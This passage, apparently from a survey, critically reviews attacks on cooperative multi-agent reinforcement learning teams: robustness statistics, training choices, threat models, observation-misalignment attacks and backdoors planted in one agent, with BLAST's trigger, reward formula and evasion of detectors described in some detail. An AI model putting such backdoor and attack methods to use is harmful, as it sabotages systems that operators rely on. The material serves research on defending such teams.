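Their evidence is a table of correlations. For every pair of disturbances, they computed whether the teams that did well under one also did well under the other. They then used an analysis of variance to test whether the correlations depend on the number of agents affected, and separately on the kind of disturbance (observations, actions or environment). The share of the variation that each factor explains follows from the reported statistics:

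| Factor | Robustness | Share explained | Resilience | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations, actions or environment | F(2, 153) = 9.53 | 11% | F(2, 153) = 14.51 | 16% |
| One agent or all agents | F(1, 142) = 4.36 | 3% | F(1, 142) = 7.00 | 5% |

The kind of disturbance clearly matters. The number of agents explains very little, and even that may be an overestimate. The second test used 144 correlations, but the 12 disturbances of observations and actions form only 66 different pairs, so it seems to include most pairs twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the F value for robustness to about 2, which could easily arise by chance. The test can only show that some correlations are lower than others, not that the two groups are "uncorrelated", as Li et al. describe them.

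Their main example is a team that tolerates action noise in all agents but fails under observation noise in one. The type of noise and the number of affected agents both change, so the example can't show which caused the failure.

The teams in this comparison were also not trained against disturbances, so the correlations describe only differences in robustness among ordinary teams. Developers usually want to know whether training all agents against disturbances protects the team when one agent is attacked. On that question, Li et al. cite an earlier method, M3DDPG, which trained agents against small disturbances of every agent and failed under large disturbances of a single agent. This supports their conclusion, but the disturbances also differed in size, which could explain the failure.

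They also show that teams trained to expect a traitor, using the method from *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, remain vulnerable to another kind of disturbance, false observations. That paper reported that the same training gave some protection against altered observations. Partial protection would be consistent with both results.

### Training choices that helped or hurt

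Several of the choices that Li et al. varied need explaining. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) estimates how much better an action turned out than expected by blending the actual rewards of several steps with the critic's predictions. PopArt continually rescales the values that the critic predicts. ReLU and Leaky ReLU are functions inside a network; ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, while Leaky ReLU only shrinks them. Early stopping means keeping the best version of a team seen during training instead of the last one.

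The table lists the choices with a significant overall effect. The last column gives the average change divided by its standard deviation across the comparisons, which makes the effects comparable. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Training choice | Effect | t statistic | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster learning for the critic than for the policy | Helped | 10.02 | 0.79 |
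| GAE | Hurt | 7.44 | 0.72 |
| More exploration (MAPPO and HAPPO) | Helped | 6.64 | 0.64 |
| Sharing one set of weights | Hurt | 7.01 | 0.55 |
| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU | Helped | 6.31 | 0.50 |
| Early stopping | Helped | 6.16 | 0.48 |
| PopArt | Hurt | 4.84 | 0.47 |

These statistics pool clean reward, robustness and resilience, so a choice can score well by improving play without an attack. Pooling also makes the results look more certain than they are, because the three measures come from the same trained teams and aren't independent. Most of the tests use 162 comparisons, which matches 18 tasks, three algorithms and three measures. The test of shared weights also uses 162, even though HAPPO can't share weights.

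Early stopping is the only choice that clearly helps under attack in particular. On average, it raised robustness by 13.6%, clean reward by 2.9% and resilience by 2.5%. However, some improvement was inevitable because Li et al. picked the version with the highest sum of these three measures. A developer could copy this method only by running the attacks throughout training.

Sharing weights is the most relevant choice for StarCraft, where most teams do it. Li et al. suggest it makes a team more vulnerable because each agent comes to expect all the others to follow its own policy. But they found that sharing helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs, and they recommend it for such teams.

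To see whether their more surprising findings hold elsewhere, they switched off three choices in MAPPO on common benchmarks. These are average rewards without any attack:

| Task | Default | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Without shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3m | 18.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 28.7 | 28.1 | 28.8 | 25.2 |
| Ant 4x2 | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
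| HalfCheetah 6x1 | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

(The rewards on 2s3z exceed SMAC's usual maximum of 20, so the scale must be different there.)

Separate weights cut the team's reward on 3m by more than a third but raised Ant's by 41%. Removing GAE made no real difference in StarCraft but cut HalfCheetah's reward by two thirds. A developer who followed the overall advice to switch off GAE and PopArt would badly hurt the performance of a team that controls a simulated robot's joints. The benchmark check doesn't cover attacks on StarCraft teams, because Li et al. measured only clean reward there.

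Some of the advice also fails when settings are combined. Li et al. took the best settings for each task and used a regression to estimate how much each choice contributed alongside others. A faster critic and switching off PopArt had clearly positive weights, but leaky ReLU and switching off GAE, both of which they recommend, had negative ones.

The best settings for each task improved clean reward by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. These percentages are more meaningful than most in this field because they compare the change with the gap between the default team and an untrained one, much like the measure $D$ for particle tasks. But Li et al. chose the settings using the same results they reported, which exaggerates the benefit. The same settings also improved ERNIE, a robust training method that Li et al. did not use to choose them. Its robustness rose by 65.8%, which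 is better evidence that the settings matter.

### The same algorithm with different practice

Other researchers keep the algorithm fixed and vary the team's training. In their work on interaction-breaking attacks, Lee and colleagues trained QMIX in nine ways, each for ten million steps after the same kind of initial training, and tested every version against the same attacks. Training against FGSM and training with WALL both often worked well against the attack used in training but poorly against the new interaction-breaking attack.

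Even small changes to the attack used in training had large effects. The paper's own method, IBAL, trains teams with parts of their observations blanked out. Altering those same parts with FGSM instead lowered the team's win rate in the same test from 88.4% to 38.5% on 8m and from 88.7% to 77.6% on MMM. Using random noise lowered it to 78.1% and 71.9%. The differences between these three versions of one method are as large as many of the differences between algorithms.

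*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) compared training methods for four agents that have to find their way across a small grid. It used PPO throughout and tested each method under 21 attack settings:

| Training | No attack | Worst attack setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Training against attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| The same, with a term that rewards stable decisions | 95.0% | 77.5% |

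The extra term raised success in the worst setting by 18 points but raised the average over all 21 settings by only 2.4, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed most of its value. The researchers also tried to stabilise finished policies without retraining them. This gave the strongest mathematical guarantee that a small change to an observation wouldn't change the agent's decision, but the decisions themselves got worse, and success without an attack fell below 60%.

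Practice can also be too pessimistic. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) trained VDN and QMIX on the map 3s_vs_5z as if, with probability $\rho$, the game would move to the worst possible next state. The value of the future then becomes

$$(1 - \rho)\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \rho \min_{s'} V(s').$$

If a team expects 15 more points on average and none in the worst case, it values its position at 13.5 when $\rho$ is 0.1, but at only 7.5 when $\rho$ is 0.5. Small values of $\rho$ improved both algorithms under conditions that differed from training, but large values made them overcautious and lowered their win rates.

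### No consistently robust family of algorithms

Li et al. found no significant overall difference between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, though MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions and the other two with disturbed observations. MADDPG may handle disturbed actions better because it adds noise to its agents' actions throughout training, so the team always practises with small errors. Li et al. attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO on disturbed observations to their centralised critic, but MADDPG has one too.

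The ranking of algorithms that combine Q-values also changes with the attack. VDN teams did much worse than QMIX teams when Hu and Zhang attacked several of 25 Marines at a few moments, but slightly better than QMIX teams under the Wolfpack attack. MAPPO's lead over QMIX in MARLSafe's state test disappeared when the attacker controlled one unit's actions.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. These are the safety costs in the robot-hand task of Zhu and colleagues, under the version of their attack that targets the cost, with one, two or three of the six agents compromised:

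| Algorithm | No attack | One agent | Two agents | Three agents | Increase, one agent | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 40.4 | 61% |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 8.3 | – |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 6.0 | 83% |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 8.4 | 31% |

With one compromised agent, WCMASAC has the smallest increase in cost in points but the largest in percent. MAPPO-Lag has the lowest cost in every column, so an operator who cares about accidents should probably choose it, even though it has no percentage figure. Win rates have the same problem, since a team that falls from 100% to 60% loses more than one that falls from 70% to 50% but still wins more games.

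Testing every algorithm against the same attack isn't always fair, because an attack can work better against some algorithms than others. With one compromised agent, the version above raised HASAC-Lag's cost by 8.4. The version that aims for high reward raised it by 14.5, although it was weaker against the other three algorithms. A comparison based on the first version alone would underestimate the danger to HASAC-Lag. It is safer to run several attacks on each algorithm and compare the worst results.

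Training settings also complicate comparisons between algorithms. In nine of the 18 tasks that Li et al. studied, these settings affected performance more than the choice between the three algorithms did. MARLSafe tested one configuration each of QMIX and MAPPO, so the results of its state test may reflect the settings as much as the algorithms.

Benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning still rarely test the effect of a single bad team member. *RobustRLlib* (2026) compares existing test suites by criteria such as the number of robust algorithms and whether they include delays or combined disturbances, but has no criterion for compromised agents. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) comes closer by testing teams with faulty agents at increasing levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the same agent may malfunction in training and testing.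 At the next, the faulty agent can change at every step. At the hardest, the faults in testing differ from those in training and can affect several agents at once. Running tests like these on several algorithms, with several settings each, could distinguish teams that have learned to work around one particular member from teams that can cope with the loss of any member.

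## What the attacker must control and know

How worrying a low win rate is depends on what the attacker needed to cause it. For example, sending false reports to a traffic light takes much less access than replacing a drone's policy.

The table lists the main attacks in order of how much the attacker must control, from least to most. "Simulator" means the attacker can play many practice games with the trained team in a copy of the environment.

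| Attack | What it controls | Which agents | When | Needs beforehand | Needs during the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues, longest false queue | Part of the observation | One junction, fixed | Every step | Nothing | Nothing |
| Standen and colleagues | Messages received | One at a time, chosen | A chosen share of steps | Weights | Messages and observations |
| Lin and colleagues | Observations | One, fixed | Every step | Weights, simulator, reward | That agent's observations |
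| Pham and colleagues (c-MBA) | Observations | One or more, fixed or chosen | Every step | Weights, recorded play | True state |
| Zhou and Liu (RTCA) | Observations | One or two, changing | Every step | Weights, simulator, reward, true state | True state, all observations |
| *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (AdapAM) | Observations | One at a time, changing | Up to every step | Simulator, reward, true state, recorded observations and actions | True state, chosen agent's observations |
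| Andam and colleagues, Misalign | Observations | All, or a chosen subset | Every step | Recorded observations | All observations |
| Andam and colleagues, Hadamard | Observations | All, or a random subset | Every step | Number of agents, size and range of observations | Nothing |
| Hu and Zhang | Actions | One or several, fixed | A few steps | Q-values, simulator, reward, true state | Those agents' observations |
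| Lee and colleagues (Wolfpack) | Actions | One, then its likely helpers | Four steps per attack | Simulator, reward, true state | True state |
| Li and colleagues (AMI) | Whole policy | One, fixed | Every step | Simulator, reward, true state | That agent's observations |
| *BLAST* | Whole policy, retrained | One, fixed | 20 or 40 steps after a trigger | Simulator that can rewind, reward, teammates' policies | That agent's observations, control of an enemy unit |

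c-MBA, RTCA, AdapAM and Wolfpack use the true state during the game, so they could not work from inside a hijacked team member. The attacks by Lin and colleagues and by Hu and Zhang, along with AMI and BLAST, need only what the compromised agent observes during the game. They are therefore the best guide to what someone with one hijacked drone could do, although all four must first be trained in a simulator.

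### How published surveys sort the attacks

*SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023) surveys 57 papers on attacks that happen after training and on defences against them. It distinguishes five methods of attack. An attacker can change an agent's actions, change its observations, change the messages that agents send one another, send harmful messages of its own, or act within the rules in a way that confuses the other agents.

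AMI and the blocker that lay on the ground belong in the last group. The survey calls this kind of attack the most feasible but also the most difficult and least effective. That assessment is based mostly on contests between opponents, and it doesn't carry over to a hijacked team member, because a team member can also withhold help the others rely on, while an opponent can only confuse them. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues applied this kind of attack to a cooperative team, where one compromised agent's behaviour creates natural observations that harm its teammates.

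The survey also proposes describing an attack by its size, timing and location, which supports having separate columns for the agents and the steps. It sorts attackers by knowledge into white-box, black-box and those with no information. These labels describe what the attacker knows about the target's algorithm, not whether the attacker has a simulator.

Backdoors fall outside this survey because the attacker plants them during training, but *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers them. It classifies attacks by whether they happen during or after training, and by whether they target states, actions, rewards or the model itself.

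Attacks during a team's training are easy to confuse with attacks after it. In Hu and Zhang's attack, the team had finished learning and only the attacker was still training, but Andam and colleagues list it as an attack during training.

### Setting an action and inducing it

An attacker that sets an agent's actions can do at least as much harm as one that falsifies its observations. Let $V(s, u)$ be the team's expected future reward if the compromised agent takes action $u$ and the attack then continues. Then

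$$\min_{u} V(s, u) \;\leq\; \min_{\lVert \tilde{o} - o \rVert \leq \epsilon} V\big(s, \pi^i(\tilde{o})\big).$$

The left side allows every action in the game, while the right side allows only those the agent's own policy $\pi^i$ would choose after some false observation $\tilde{o}$ within the budget.

An attacker who controls only an agent's observations can do almost as much damage as one who controls its actions. When Lin and colleagues set the Stalker's actions directly, the team's reward fell by 10.65 points, and their best false observations lowered it by 10.62. The gap was much larger with weaker false observations. Under JSMA with fixed steps of 0.1, the team won 81% to 83% of its games when the attacker aimed for the learned harmful actions, but only 2% when it aimed for the action with the lowest Q-value. Under direct control, the learned actions were slightly more harmful than the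 lowest-Q ones, with win rates of 0% and 1%. An observation attacker evidently has to consider which actions it can induce as well as which ones hurt the team. Lin and colleagues' OWR policy is meant to do this through an extra training term that penalises actions whose Q-values are far below that of the agent's preferred action.

The inequality assumes that both attackers may intervene at every step. If they may intervene only once, false observations can be the stronger attack, because most SMAC agents have a memory. If a Marine receives one false report that the enemy is far to the north, it may keep walking north for several steps after its observations are accurate again. An attacker that instead forces the Marine one step north puts no false report in its memory, so the Marine may turn back at once. Standen and colleagues warn in their survey that an attacker could target an agent's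 memory so that a single-step attack affects later steps.

Control of an agent's actions is harder to get than control of its observations. Hu and Zhang call it a stronger assumption, but defend it with the example of a faulty machine, which may act wrongly even though its sensors work.

### What "black-box" leaves open

AMI counts as a black-box attack, but the attacker trains against its teammates in a simulator, so it needs working copies of their policies, or at least a team that behaves very similarly.

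Someone with a working copy of a neural network can often read its weights. AMI doesn't use the weights, but a real attacker with the same access might well have them.

AdapAM's paper calls its setting "strict black-box" and criticizes AMI for assuming that the attacker controls an agent's actions, which it says is rare in practice. Yet AdapAM's own threat model gives the attacker full control of the chosen agent's actions while training the attack, as a driver might override a self-driving car. The attacker may not need this control, since the published training procedure only injects false observations, but it does need the simulator.

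An attacker who copies a policy by imitation needs less access than one who uses a simulator, but still needs recorded pairs of observations and actions. Before the work of Andam and colleagues, every black-box attack on a trained cooperative team assumed at least this much access, except attacks that only add noise.

Greater control can make up for missing knowledge. A Stalker acting at random was nearly enough to make its team lose every game on 2s3z, and an attacker can choose random actions without knowing the policy, the state or the reward. An attacker who knows little and can only make small changes to observations has a much harder task.

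### Making agents disagree about what they observe

Andam and colleagues designed two attacks for such an attacker, Misalign and Hadamard. In Misalign, the attacker can read and alter the agents' observations but never learns their actions, rewards or policies. Someone who intercepts sensor data on a network would be in this position. In Hadamard, the attacker can add disturbances but can't read anything, like someone who interferes with GPS signals. It knows only how many agents there are and the size and range of their observations.

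Both attacks try to make the agents disagree. StarCraft units, for example, can't concentrate their fire on the weakest enemy if each perceives a different one as the weakest.

Andam and colleagues explain the idea with two agents that must catch a target together. In a version with invented numbers, the target is at (5, 5) and both agents go where they perceive it. They catch it if both end up within 1.5 of it and no more than 1 apart. The attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 1.

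| Shifts | Agent 1 goes to | Agent 2 goes to | Distance apart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction: (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 0 | Caught |
| Perpendicular: (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (6, 6) | (6, 4) | 2 | Missed |
| Opposite: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (6, 6) | (4, 4) | 2.83 | Missed |

Each agent ends up 1.41 from the target in every row, but the agents fail only when their errors are in different directions.

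To find such shifts, the Misalign attacker trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from everyone else's, $o_{-i}$. It then looks for the disturbances $\delta$ that make the predictions worst:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \big\lVert f(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\rVert^2.$$

In the pursuit game, both agents normally receive the same coordinates, so a well-trained network predicts that they match. The error is then $\lVert \delta_1 - \delta_2 \rVert^2$, which is 0, 4 and 8 for the three rows. Misalign would push the agents in opposite directions.

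The Hadamard attack can't measure disagreement, so it uses a fixed recipe. Three or more directions can't all be opposite to one another, but many can be perpendicular if the observation contains enough numbers. The attacker takes one row per agent from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually perpendicular, and multiplies it by the budget:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 \\ \delta_2 \end{pmatrix} = \epsilon \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta_1 \cdot \delta_2 = \epsilon^2 (1 - 1) = 0.$$

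With $\epsilon = 1$, these are the perpendicular shifts in the table. The construction works only for sizes that are powers of two, so if an observation has 15 numbers, the attack changes eight and leaves the other seven unchanged.

### Results on 22 tasks

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on ten foraging tasks, six tasks in which robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and six StarCraft battles. They compared these attacks with random noise, a white-box attack, and an imitation attack that had access to the agents' actions as well as their observations.

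In six of the ten foraging tasks, one of the new attacks did at least as well as the imitation attack. Misalign also beat imitation at many budgets in five of the six StarCraft battles, and it came close to the white-box attack in two battles. However, the imitation attacker learned from only 5,000 steps of play, and it might have regained its advantage with more data.

Misalign was already strong with observations from 1,000 steps, which is between five and six minutes of play in StarCraft, and more data didn't consistently help. By comparison, c-MBA used a million recorded steps.

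Some of the harm came from delay, with Misalign making games last up to 286% longer in one foraging task. At small budgets, it sometimes shortened them, by almost 10% in one case.

The Hadamard attack consistently beat random noise in foraging and in the warehouse, but often did not in StarCraft. Its perpendicular directions can explain only part of its success, because random patterns of +1 and −1 as long as a warehouse observation (71 to 351 numbers) are already within a few degrees of perpendicular. Persistence is a more likely reason. If the attacker keeps the same matrix for a whole game, it pushes each agent the same way at every step, whereas most random noise partly cancels out over time.

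These attacks are much less relevant to a team with one compromised member. Andam and colleagues found that Misalign remained strong when it targeted at least 50% of the agents. Counting pairs of agents gives a rough idea of why it needs so many. In a team of ten, falsifying one agent's observations misaligns it with the other nine, which affects 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%. Falsifying five agents' observations affects 35 pairs, or 78%.

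The attacker can also use the network that predicts observations to choose targets. It picks the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the others', since they hold the information that most of the team shares. Andam and colleagues combined this method with Hadamard disturbances and compared it with choosing targets at random. In a foraging task where three agents have to act on the food together, using the method to choose one target lowered the reward by at most 3.8 percentage points more than a random choice, while using it to choose two lowered the reward by 33 to 58 points more. In a different task with three agents, using it to choose one target lowered the reward by up to 19 points more than a random choice.

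### Backdoors in one team member

Some attackers plant a backdoor in an agent before the team plays. The agent then behaves normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears.

One4All (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) plants a backdoor in one member of a team. *BLAST* says that the distance between agents triggers the backdoor, and the compromised agent then takes a specified action that makes the team fail. According to Andam and colleagues, the attacker needs the observations, actions and rewards from training, but not the policy or the environment. An earlier backdoor from Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2022) is also planted in one agent, but it relies on an extra network during the game to time the attack.

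BLAST needs no extra network. Its paper describes two possible attackers. One joins a shared system as an ordinary user, retrains a copy of the working policy and puts it into the team. The other runs a company that trains policies for customers. In StarCraft, the trigger is an enemy unit moving through a set sequence of positions relative to the compromised agent over four or five steps. The agent then sabotages its team for 20 steps on the 3m and 8m maps, or 40 on 2s3z.

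During those steps of training, the attacker replaces the agent's reward with

$$r = (1 - \lambda)\, r^{FS} + \lambda\, r^{AD}.$$

$r^{FS}$ increases as the teammates' next observations get closer to a recorded failure. $r^{AD}$ counts the teammates whose next action changes because of what the compromised agent did. To compute $r^{AD}$, the attacker plays one step normally, rewinds the simulator and the agents' memories, and replays the step with the harmful action. This requires much more access than the ability to edit some training data, which is how the paper summarises the attacker's powers.

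Against a VDN team, $r^{FS}$ alone cut the win rate by 84.4%, $r^{AD}$ alone by 16.4%, and an equal mix by 96.7%. Changing teammates' next actions is not enough, presumably because many of the changed actions are harmless. AMI's designers added their oracle to address the same problem.

The next table gives the teams' win rates with the equal mix:

| Map | Algorithm | No backdoor | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, triggered |
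|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

An operator who tested the team without the trigger would find win rates only 1.5 to 7.1 points below normal. MAPPO teams performed somewhat better after the trigger, but the backdoor also lowered their win rates more in ordinary games, so it may simply have been harder to implant.

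The BLAST paper attributes these collapses to leverage, meaning one agent drags down the rest. In the games it describes, the compromised agent left the fight and moved about in its teammates' view. Some of them followed it into bad positions, and the team stopped concentrating its fire. But the loss of a fighter might be enough to explain the collapses. Forty steps is most of a normal battle on 2s3z, and Hu and Zhang needed only about four changed actions to defeat a team on 3m. The experiments don't include an agent that merely stands still for the same 20 or 40 steps, so they can't separate the two explanations.

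Existing detectors mostly failed to find the BLAST backdoor. One detector, BIRD, checks for sudden drops in reward when a suspected trigger appears, and it identified two of nine compromised policies. BLAST does no harm until the trigger is complete, so the reward does not drop suddenly while the trigger is happening.

Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) tested an earlier version of the attack on VDN and QMIX in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This version reversed the agent's normal reward instead of steering the teammates towards a recorded failure. Its success rate was 91.6%, and performance changed by 3.7% when nobody used the trigger.

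A backdoor can also reach an agent that no attacker has tampered with directly. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) studies agents that learn from one another's policies. The attack requires several malicious agents, each holding one part of the backdoor. A benign agent that learns from all of them combines the parts in its own policy. Each part is harder to detect than a complete backdoor.

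### Teammates that had no chance to adapt

In nearly all of these experiments, only the attacker learns. *Model and Method* argues that this may exaggerate the danger. The paper's own attack starts during training, so the team can respond to it. The attacker disturbs agents' choice of actions only slightly, so that the other agents can't distinguish the attack from the random exploration that is a normal part of learning.

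Experiments with frozen teammates are usually justified on the grounds that operators freeze a policy before deploying it, an argument Gleave and colleagues made for two-player games. AMI and AdapAM both assume this. If the deployed team will be frozen, these experiments test the attack under the right conditions.

This only partly answers the objection, because a frozen team can still have trained with compromised members before its weights were fixed, and its agents can use their memories to recognise a bad teammate during a game. With one unit disabled on 2s3z, IBAL teams won most of their games and ordinary teams won none, although both were frozen during the tests. The collapses are therefore evidence about teams with ordinary training and don't show that every cooperative team has to be this fragile.

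Letting the team keep learning would not necessarily help either. In the earlier game, three agents earn 10 only if they all pick the same target, and the compromised agent has switched from A to B. The two teammates could recover the full reward by switching to B as well, but if only one of them switches, the team still gets 0. If each independently tries B in 5% of rounds, they try it together about once in 400 rounds. An attacker that is also still learning could then go back to A.

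If a team keeps learning, an attacker can also target the learning itself. Standen and colleagues warn in their survey that an attacker could feed such a team experience that teaches it a poor policy. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* proves a result of this kind for strongly monotone games, in which each agent has its own payoff and there is exactly one equilibrium. An attacker who falsifies the payoffs that a single agent observes can make the whole group settle away from that equilibrium. The total falsification needed grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. These games differ from StarCraft teams with a shared reward, but the proof covers every learning algorithm known to approach the equilibrium at a polynomial rate. In *Model and Method*'s experiments on cooperative teams, small disturbances during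 training also did significant damage, even though the agents could adapt to them.
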